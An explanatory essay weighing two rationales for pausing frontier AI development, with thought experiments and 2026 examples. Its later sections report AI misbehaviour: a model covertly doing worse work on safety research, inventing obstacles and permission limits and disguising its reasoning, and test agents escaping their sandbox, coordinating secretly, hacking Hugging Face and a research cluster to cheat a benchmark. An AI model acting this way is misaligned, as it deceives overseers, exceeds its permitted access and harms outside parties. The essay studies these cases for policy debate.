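# Reasons for pausing frontier AI development: buying time and avoiding dangerous periods

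## What is a pause in frontier AI development, and what are the two reasons for one?

Frontier AI development means building AI systems more capable than any that exist. A pause would stop this work for a set time or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. By 2026, senior people at AI companies had taken up milder versions of the idea. Employees signed a statement on pacing development in July, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) held back some of its training in August, and the chief executive of its competitor Anthropic argued for a slower pace in September.

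People who want to stop or slow frontier AI development give two reasons. Some want safety research, security and law to have time to catch up. Others think a particular stretch of development is dangerous in itself and want to avoid it. The two reasons often appear in the same paragraph, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what could be paused.

### How a frontier company uses its compute

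The AI industry uses "compute" to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), measures it in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, roughly 17 times the figure two years earlier.

A company divides this capacity among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models to answer people's requests, which engineers call inference. Capability research makes AI able to do more. Safety research makes AI less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and half for research and training. Epoch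 AI also estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

Neither split shows how much of the research was safety research, and an outsider would struggle to find out. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and drafts AI policy, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work. That would make it hard for a regulator to stop capabilities research without also stopping safety research.

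The big training runs that make the news are also only a minority of capability research. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of R&D compute spending. Three companies is a small sample, and the shares measure dollars, not calculations performed, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a company that cancels only its next big run would continue most of its capability research.

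### AI that helps to build its successors

AI systems now do some AI research. *When AI builds itself* presents internal figures from Anthropic showing that by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

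In a more open-ended trial, humans and AI agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic still considers its models much worse than its staff at choosing what to work on.

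If that gap closes, AI systems could do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which could then do that research better. This is recursive self-improvement. Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs its successor with no human help, which Anthropic wrote it had not yet achieved. Others use it for the partial version already under way. In either case, it is uncertain how fast AI would improve, because when one step speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck. Anthropic, for example, has found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

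A model matters to the design of a pause even before its release, because the company may already be using it to speed up development of the next one.

### Halts, slowdowns, holds and delayed releases

In 2023, a group of people who all thought AI might destroy the world debated pausing its development, but they could not agree on what a pause was. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on his blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts their positions into five, from a simple six-month stop to a total ban. The word "pause" is still used for at least four different measures.

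A halt stops capabilities from advancing at all. The AI Futures Project describes a crude way to order one: require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Some progress would still continue, because companies could stockpile training data and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

A slowdown, or pacing, lets capabilities advance at a deliberately limited rate. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei, 2026). The AI Futures Project's version would reserve, say, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving about 5% for capability research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes giving companies incentives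 to move people and compute from automated AI research to applications or safety work if that research crosses a specified risk threshold.

How slow a slowdown would be depends on how fast one expects AI to progress without it. Someone who expects steady progress would take "slowdown" to mean a pace slower than today's. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects comments from people who signed or supported the July statement, and several of them expect AI research to accelerate enormously once AI does it. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be much faster than today's.

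A pause by one company on its own training is narrower still, and OpenAI's is the main example. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company "paused frontier training efforts" and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (ETV Bharat, 2026) describes a more limited pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It kept its largest run on hold for longer while staff tested new safety controls on smaller runs, and work on other models continued.

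People disagree about how much a laboratory achieves by pausing alone. Anthropic thinks one laboratory could stop immediately but would accomplish much less alone, because the main effect would be to change which laboratory leads. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom Zvi quotes, thinks each person or laboratory that stops makes it easier for the next to do so.

A delayed release differs from a pause in development because the model already exists. In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety requirements, but said that more models were in development, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Governments can also impose delays. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* reports that the US government had blocked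 new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. Keeping a model from the public protects people from its misuse but does not by itself slow capability research. If staff keep using the model for that research, the company gets further ahead of what outsiders know about.

### Two rationales and two tests

The buying-time rationale for a pause rests on what people will learn or build during it. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July statement, gives a good example in a comment Zvi reprints. Thomas would use slower development to get much better at understanding what goes on inside models, give independent auditors plenty of practice, automate alignment research and strengthen biosecurity.

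The dangerous-period rationale for a pause is that a particular stretch of time or development is dangerous. Irving argues that it is not rational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier laboratory right now because the situation is very dangerous. This argument does not depend on what those researchers would do instead.

Someone who thinks the danger is high could favor a pause for either reason. Thomas, for example, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40%, but that estimate covers the whole course of AI development, not the next few months. Thomas still wants a slowdown so that people can do the work that would lower that chance.

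Two thought experiments distinguish the reasons for a pause. The empty-pause test is whether a pause would still be worth having if nobody learned or built anything during it. If so, avoiding a dangerous period is enough to justify it. The ordinary-months test is whether a pause would still be worth having if the coming months were no more dangerous than any others. If so, the time gained is enough to justify it. A pause that passes both tests is justified by either reason alone. A pause that fails both has downsides, such as delaying new medicines, and no benefit.

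An example with invented figures shows how the tests work. Call the chance of a catastrophe in a given month, provided none has happened yet, the hazard. Suppose that automating AI research takes twelve months at a hazard of 2% a month, for a total risk of 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Now suppose a six-month pause comes first. If researchers use it to halve the hazard, the risk over the following year falls to about 11.4%. If they do nothing useful, the risk is still 21.5% and merely starts later. The case for this pause rests mainly on buying time, along with whatever six more months of safety are worth to the people who live through them.

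In a different version of the example, the danger depends on when development happens. The risk from developing AI is 2% a month for the next six months, perhaps because of a confrontation between two governments, and falls to 0.2% a month when the confrontation ends. Six months of development would carry a total risk of about 11.4% now, but only about 1.2% afterwards. A six-month pause would therefore be well worth having even if no safety research were done during it.

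Most real arguments fall between these cases, because the danger people have in mind usually depends on the stage of development, not the date. If people do nothing useful during a pause before a dangerous stage, they will face the same danger when they reach that stage later.

### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The pause would not have covered existing products or ordinary AI research. The letter has collected more than 31,000 signatures.

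The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for laboratories to spend a six-month pause developing and implementing "shared safety protocols" with outside experts, with independent auditors checking them. Meanwhile, developers and policymakers were to speed up work on regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published days later, described the institute's "central hope" that companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It compared the plan to the 1970s, when biologists suspended experiments on recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules, and then resumed their work.

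The 2023 request for a six-month pause was a request to buy time. The case for it doesn't depend on 2023 being an unusual year, since shared protocols would be as useful in any other. It depends almost entirely on what gets done during the pause. Alexander argued at the time that if the six months passed without results, everybody would be more or less back where they started, and perhaps worse off, because better chips would have accumulated in the meantime.

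Two phrases in the letter might suggest that the pause was meant to avoid a dangerous period. The first, "That point is now," answers a remark by OpenAI that at some point it might become important to have independent review before training and to limit the growth of compute. It therefore concerns when oversight should begin, and the signatories do not argue that the six months ahead were unusually hazardous. The second is the reference to stepping back from a "dangerous race" to ever-larger models. Such a race has no end date, so its danger is a poor reason for choosing six months in particular.

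The weak point of the letter's proposal is the six-month length. The letter's own standard is that powerful systems should wait until people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which has no fixed duration. The institute conceded that the work it listed would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that the pause would at least channel political will. Amodei later complained that nobody could say what to do with the extra time in 2023. His complaint addresses the right issue, because the whole case for the pause depended on how the time would be used.

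### The statement of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories are employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Readers have often taken it for a call to pause, though it contains no start date, duration or limit on anyone's training. Senator Bernie Sanders told the companies that their scientists had asked for "a pause button", and The Straits Times reported a call for the government to help slow the release of advanced models. Fortune (2026) more accurately described tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

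The signatories therefore want the option to pause, which is worth having if there is a fair chance of wanting to use it. They say society may need "to buy time" to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. The ordinary-months test gives the same result here as it did for the 2023 letter.

The 2023 signatories wanted a pause because they worried about AI getting more powerful in general. The 2026 signatories expect to need one at a particular stage, the automation of AI research, when they see a real risk that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Avoiding that dangerous period is only part of the reason to pause. The problem they describe is that understanding falls behind, so if it didn't improve during the pause, the same acceleration would start when the pause ended. The danger is their reason for pausing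 at that stage, but most of the benefit would come from work done during the pause.

The signatories' personal comments touch on both reasons for a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that going slower would give "much-needed time to make it go well". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worries that safety work will not keep up and that margins for error will shrink. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign but gave a buying-time reason on a podcast that week. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing might be necessary to give society enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

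People often, and reasonably, give both reasons at once. In one essay, Amodei fears what AI agents might be able to do within 6 to 12 months and also wants another year or two for alignment research. But the two reasons can justify different pauses. Someone who wants time for research will want access to the best models and enough compute to study them, while someone who thinks working with those models is the danger will want that work to stop too.

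## How could extra time make advanced AI safer?

The argument for buying time is that capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, and that a halt would let safety work catch up. This justifies a pause only if people can do that work with existing models and their progress outweighs the losses from delay.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in an essay on "capability restraint", meaning deliberate limits on AI development for the sake of safety. He argues that at each stage people need enough time to make sure the AIs they build next won't destroy humanity, and that humanity dies if they run out of time. People who think AI poses no such risk can consistently reject any slowdown, but anyone who admits that only a slowdown would save humanity in some realistic scenarios, and still rejects one, is in effect planning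 to die in those scenarios.

Delay also has downsides, and Carlsmith estimates how much the safety work would have to achieve to outweigh them. Suppose that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would end ordinary deaths and every other threat to civilization. Then each year without it, about 0.75% of the world's population, or roughly 60 million people, die who would otherwise have lived. Civilization is also exposed for another year to engineered pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers, a risk Carlsmith puts at about 0.1%. On these assumptions, one more year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The threshold is near 0.1 for someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilization and near 1 for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

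Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily meet that standard for years, though maybe not for decades, since researchers would solve the easiest problems first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose calculation Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and concludes that a few years of delay is about the most that could be worthwhile. His conclusion holds even if the initial risk is 99%, because it depends on how fast the risk falls. A year of research that lowers the risk from 5% to 3% is worthwhile even by Bostrom's stricter standard, while a year that leaves a 50% risk unchanged achieves nothing. So the argument for buying time depends on how much safety work people can do each year.

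### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks his 2023 objection to a pause, "what would you do with the extra time?", no longer applies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his answer as greater "operational excellence" (roughly, carrying out known precautions without mistakes), alignment, interpretability, and more time for testing. He also wants time for public deliberation. Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), written when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds protection against theft. More chips and AI assistants would greatly speed up some of this work but barely speed up other parts.

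Alignment research is probably the easiest work to speed up. Much of it consists of training versions of a model in slightly different ways and measuring how each behaves, which a company with enough chips can do in parallel. In Anthropic's trial on supervising stronger models, the agents worked a combined 800 hours, so a larger team could in principle have finished in fewer days. A pause would also free chips for such experiments if companies stopped using them for capability research.

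Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In an essay, Amodei describes its goal as something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Researchers have worked on this for several years, and recent breakthroughs have convinced him that they have a real chance of success, but he warns that AI as a whole is further ahead and moving quickly. The order matters because a scanner that is ready two years after a dangerous model can't help anyone decide whether to release that model.

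Testing takes chips, which companies can buy, and independent experts, who take time to recruit and train. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company and check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Meanwhile, testing is getting harder. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is more likely to disguise its step-by-step reasoning, which people read to check how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder". A month is therefore more useful to testers if the models stay the same than if they keep changing.

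Karnofsky estimates that protecting models from theft could take years. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can keep improving it. Karnofsky points out that a model that was harmless when stolen might become dangerous long afterwards because of better fine-tuning or new tools. AI can help with some of the protective work, and Bensinger reports that Astra finds weaknesses in a company's systems faster. But OpenAI warns that this also makes the weaknesses easier to exploit, so AI labour speeds up attackers as well as defenders.

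Law and public debate benefit least from more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. An AI could draft a bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to bargain and vote, and people would still need time to form opinions. Amodei wants companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

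Even if AI systems end up doing most of the safety research, a pause of a few weeks may not be enough. Carlsmith agrees that automating the research is essential, because human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, but argues that it still matters how much time the AIs have. One reason is that safety research may include more work that AI can't speed up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety project and a capability project each take twelve months without AI. The safety project includes three months of work that AI can't speed up, such as outside audits and people deciding whether to trust the results. The capability project includes only one such month. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the safety project takes 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 months and the capability project takes 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 months. The safety project is now about three times as fast, but it finishes 1.8 months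 after the capability project instead of at the same time.

Nobody knows whether real safety work contains more of these unavoidable delays than capability work. One reason to think it does is that researchers can usually confirm a capability gain with a test, but confirming that a model will behave well when it has a chance to misbehave is much harder.

### Whether existing models are good enough to learn from

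In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers learn by experimenting on capable models, she said, so if companies stopped building better ones, the field would have to work with weaker ones. She pointed to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments in which simple programs learned by trial and error.

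Belrose thought little of this work had lasted. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the leading group in theoretical safety research, has since said its efforts failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell began a research programme in 2016 on machines that are uncertain what people want, and Belrose considered it mostly irrelevant to modern AI. Once researchers had large language models, they quickly learned to turn them into helpful assistants by rewarding the answers that human raters preferred. Belrose predicted that a pause would bring another winter, in which plausible but false ideas would take hold because nobody would have the evidence to refute them.

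The comparison with the years before 2020 is loose, because researchers then had no general models to study, whereas researchers in a pause would still have all the models that existed when it began. Karnofsky argued in 2023 that the best systems of the time were already good enough for people to learn "a huge amount" about alignment from them.

Amodei disagrees with Karnofsky about 2023 and is close to Belrose. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. So a person can accept Belrose's argument about 2023 and still favor a slowdown in 2026, because researchers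 would have better models to study during the extra time. This leaves open whether it would be worth waiting for even better models.

Other critics thought Belrose had misjudged the progress she was defending. One of them argued that rewarding a model for pleasant answers teaches it to play a nicer character without giving it the aims its developers intend. The failure of MIRI's theoretical work also does not show that experiments on large models will succeed. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, the theorists were likely to fail whatever they tried, and the experimenters may be failing too without knowing it. This is a fair point about how little the history proves, but it also weakens the case for buying time, because it gives no reason to think researchers would use the time successfully.

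Belrose also put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1–2%. On that estimate, even a perfectly successful pause could reduce this risk by only one or two percentage points. Carlsmith's threshold for a single year is at most about one point, so the first year might be barely worthwhile, but later years would not be. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect far more benefit from the same research. Much of the disagreement about buying time is therefore about the size of the danger.

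People who support a pause also disagree about whether researchers should work on powerful models during one. Carlsmith thinks the key goal of restraint is alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, partly because a ban lasting several decades would be hard to sustain. Someone more pessimistic might think that no research within the current approach to AI will solve alignment, or that such research will accidentally produce breakthroughs in capabilities. Carlsmith says such a person could reasonably use the time to look for ways to enhance human abilities, so that better researchers could take up the problem later. But even those researchers might eventually have to work on real AI systems, and they would then face the same difficulty.

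### How long the work might take

In 2023, Karnofsky argued that the world might need decades or more to prepare for transformative AI. He put the chance of its arriving within a few years at more than 10%, and thought that in that case the world could not realistically prepare in time. Information security would take years, and alignment would need scientific breakthroughs that nobody could put a date on, so "even decades might or might not be enough time". He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be an immediate global pause, lasting until people could see how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades or more either paused or advancing in small steps with a pause after each. He disclosed that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI and was married to Anthropic's president,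 though his conclusion hardly favored either company.

Amodei hopes for a much shorter delay. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that developers must slow down enough to get safely through the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

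The AI Futures Project disagrees about the time required. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The project does not think people are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for what Lifland calls AI companies' "nebulous" plans to use AI to speed up safety research.

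How much extra time would help depends on what kind of problem remains. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes Amodei as believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. If what remains is mainly to apply known methods carefully, a year or two could help a great deal. If the methods for superintelligent systems do not exist yet, nobody can say how long it will take to find them, and Karnofsky's decades are as defensible as Amodei's year or two. On this question, Pachocki is closer to the pessimists. He said at Astra's launch that OpenAI's methods might not be sufficient as models improve, "because progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

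### How much AI helps with safety research

An extra year or two looks more promising if AI can do a decade's worth of safety research in that time. There is little direct evidence about whether it can, because the productivity of safety research is largely unmeasured. Anthropic's trial, in which AI agents far outdid two human researchers, shows that AI can do very well on a safety problem that people have already defined and know how to score. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic critic Nathan Calvin cites a broader figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. That figure covers AI development in general, so it doesn't measure how much of the work was safety research or how much faster the research went.

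OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI models can be relied on for safety research. On August 20, OpenAI found that its new model, Astra, was doing poor work on safety and alignment tasks without saying so. Researchers had seen it add unnecessary prerequisites, abandon solutions that worked, and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, which tried to measure whether models sabotage their users' work, made no progress for days with Astra, then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

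OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks to test the pattern. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the design in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Both tasks in a pair used technically identical code, but the researchers changed the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capability research. They graded Astra's work against a list of items it could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capability research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

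According to IT之家, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded attempts in which Astra's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when the researchers excluded every attempt in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it. The researchers looked for evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, and found none. They consider excessive caution the simplest explanation, and telling Astra to be careful did widen the gap by half.

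The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points as the training continued. OpenAI found one automated grader that, in certain tests, gave higher scores to covert underperformance than to open refusals or complete answers. It also found a training dataset that made the model more likely to invent permission limits. When the researchers subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but they could not establish that the grader or the dataset had caused the behavior.

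OpenAI also checked how the model behaved in its employees' everyday work, and Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the results. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capability requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. OpenAI thinks the true rates may be higher, since in the experiment Astra usually did worse work without writing down any decision to do so.

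The people Zvi quotes disagree about how bad this is. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thinks the model is just uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to bypass their safeguards. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies that an aligned model would have said openly that it did not want to help. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks surprises like this show that developers have no idea what is going on inside their models, and that it is time to back off.

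For someone hoping to buy time, the motive matters less than the effect on the research. Astra completed about five-eighths as much of the safety version as of the capability version. That ratio comes from one set of coding tasks, so it doesn't show how much slower safety research would go overall. The invented obstacles may do more harm than the lost output, because a researcher who believes one could give up on a method that works, and would then be worse off than with no assistant.

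The episode also supports part of Belrose's objection. Sol did not behave this way, so researchers who had only Sol to study could not have discovered the problem. But once Astra existed, they needed time much more than a better model. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two weeks after it first noticed the behavior. When it published its investigation on November 4, eleven weeks after noticing the behavior, it still had not found the cause. Eleven weeks is a short time to investigate a new kind of fault, but a long time in an industry that can release a model two weeks after noticing a problem.

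### Why management may matter more than length

During a pause, researchers would have to keep making choices like the one between Astra and another model. The AI researcher Thomas Kwa argues that how well people make such choices would matter much more than how long the pause lasted. If a government ordered a pause late in AI development, Kwa would prefer a one-year pause led by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, to a three-year pause led by the average head of an AI company.

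Kwa expects AI to do most of the safety research in such a pause. With more than half of a company's resources devoted to safety, and AI able to speed up the work more than tenfold, the limits on progress would be how capable an AI people were willing to trust and how well they could understand its findings. Managers would need to use the most capable AI that was not yet misaligned, monitor it closely, and move to more capable systems as the research made them safe to use. They would also have to stop anyone from stealing what they had built, since a thief could force the pause to end.

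Kwa illustrates the choice with three hypothetical AI systems, each faster and more dangerous than the one before. The first three columns below are Kwa's figures, and the last two apply them to safety research that would take forty years without AI.

| System | Speed of research | Risk of catastrophe per year | Time needed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least capable | 10 times | 0.2% | 4 years | about 0.8% |
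| Middle | 20 times | 1% | 2 years | about 2% |
| Most capable | 40 times | 5% | 1 year | 5% |

The most capable system finishes three years sooner than the least capable one but carries about six times the risk. In a one-year pause, however, the least capable system completes only a quarter of the work. A longer pause therefore lets managers rely on a safer, slower system. Managers could also look for ways to make a system faster without making it more dangerous. Kwa suggests, for example, that training data made for alignment research might double a system's speed. The least capable system would then finish in two years at a total risk of about 0.4%.

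Kwa thinks good management could make safety research more than ten times as fast, whereas making a pause ten times as long would take immense political effort. The tenfold figure is a judgement, and there has never been a pause to test it on. One reply was that if the pause has a fixed length and alignment is very hard, everybody dies soon after it ends no matter who is in charge. In that case, a three-year pause is worth three times as much as a one-year pause because people live longer, which is a reason to want a long pause but has nothing to do with buying time for research.

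Kwa lists several ways the argument could be wrong. For example, people may still have to do safety research themselves after AI has automated capability research, because safety results are harder to verify. Managing AI well could not then produce a tenfold gain, and even the best manager would mostly need more time.

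## What would make a particular period dangerous enough to justify a pause?

The case for pausing during a dangerous period depends on how much risk people would avoid by not developing AI then, not on how well anyone manages the pause. Carlsmith's threshold for a year's delay, a cut in risk of 0.1 to 1 percentage points, gives a rough minimum. If a period's total risk is half a percentage point, a year-long pause isn't justified for someone who uses the 1-point threshold, even if the pause removes all of the risk.

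Developing AI during the period must also be riskier than doing the same work later, either because the danger passes by itself or because people use the pause to reduce it.

In 2026, people who want slower AI development have described several periods as dangerous, including the 6 to 12 months after September, the period when AI takes over AI research, and the next three years. They all cite an incident at OpenAI in July.

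### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by giving AI agents a set of very hard problems on isolated virtual computers, without many of the safeguards it puts on its products. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

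The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Each was supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and they began to divide up the work. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among those 198. Between July 10 and July 12 they got deeper into Hugging Face's servers, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the agents already had the right answers. They carried on because they had read online about an extra check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

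Some agents wrote that the activity was clearly unethical and took no part. Another noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the task, then went ahead when a different agent messaged it to go. OpenAI found that cheating by tampering with systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded this cheating.

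The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data but did not affect OpenAI's customers or products. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and other models behaved in similar ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra gave itself administrator access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic at first told Congress that the mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that account. Its assessment called the behavior misaligned because the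 models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Amodei's 6 to 12 months

Amodei accepts that the July incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he is concerned that a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expects the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

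Amodei thinks the danger could begin in 6 to 12 months, which is between March and September 2027 counting from the essay's publication. He gives no date when it would end. The 6 to 12 months are therefore closer to a deadline than to a dangerous period that people could wait out.

The evidence for misalignment is good, since several companies have watched their models attack systems that had nothing to do with the task. The evidence about future capabilities is weaker. The agents were already skilled enough to find previously unknown security flaws and combine them, but their attack reached dozens of one company's servers, far short of the entire internet. Amodei presents this as a worry and does not put a probability on it.

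His argument also assumes that misalignment will not fall as capabilities rise. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If that works, more capable agents might do less damage than the July group. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, doubts that such fixes are reliable. He argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

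### When AI takes over AI research

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress think automating AI research could be dangerous in two ways. Faster progress would bring forward risks that might otherwise arrive much later, and people would oversee less of the work. They point to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills alarmed government and industry. If AI research speeds up enough, they cannot rule out jumps in ability as large as the one Mythos made every week or even every day.

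One possible result is that attackers gain abilities before anyone has a defence. Fist and Khan worry most about engineered viruses, because companies can fix software flaws before attackers find them, but protecting people from a new disease is much harder. Another is that models improve faster than the systems that monitor them. A model with harmful tendencies that was in charge of building its successors could weaken their safeguards. The last concern is that a company could gain too much power. Companies already use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them, and if progress sped up, the same delay would put a company much further ahead of everyone else. Fist and Khan admit that this is still speculative.

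As of August, the evidence for a speedup in AI progress seemed unclear. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had found that the length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. In one of its simple forecasts, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But Epoch AI's independent index of capabilities showed no recent acceleration, and a shortage of chips or good data could keep progress at its current rate.

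METR then spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Epoch AI's index may differ partly because outsiders cannot test unreleased models. Zvi notes that including these models raises one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

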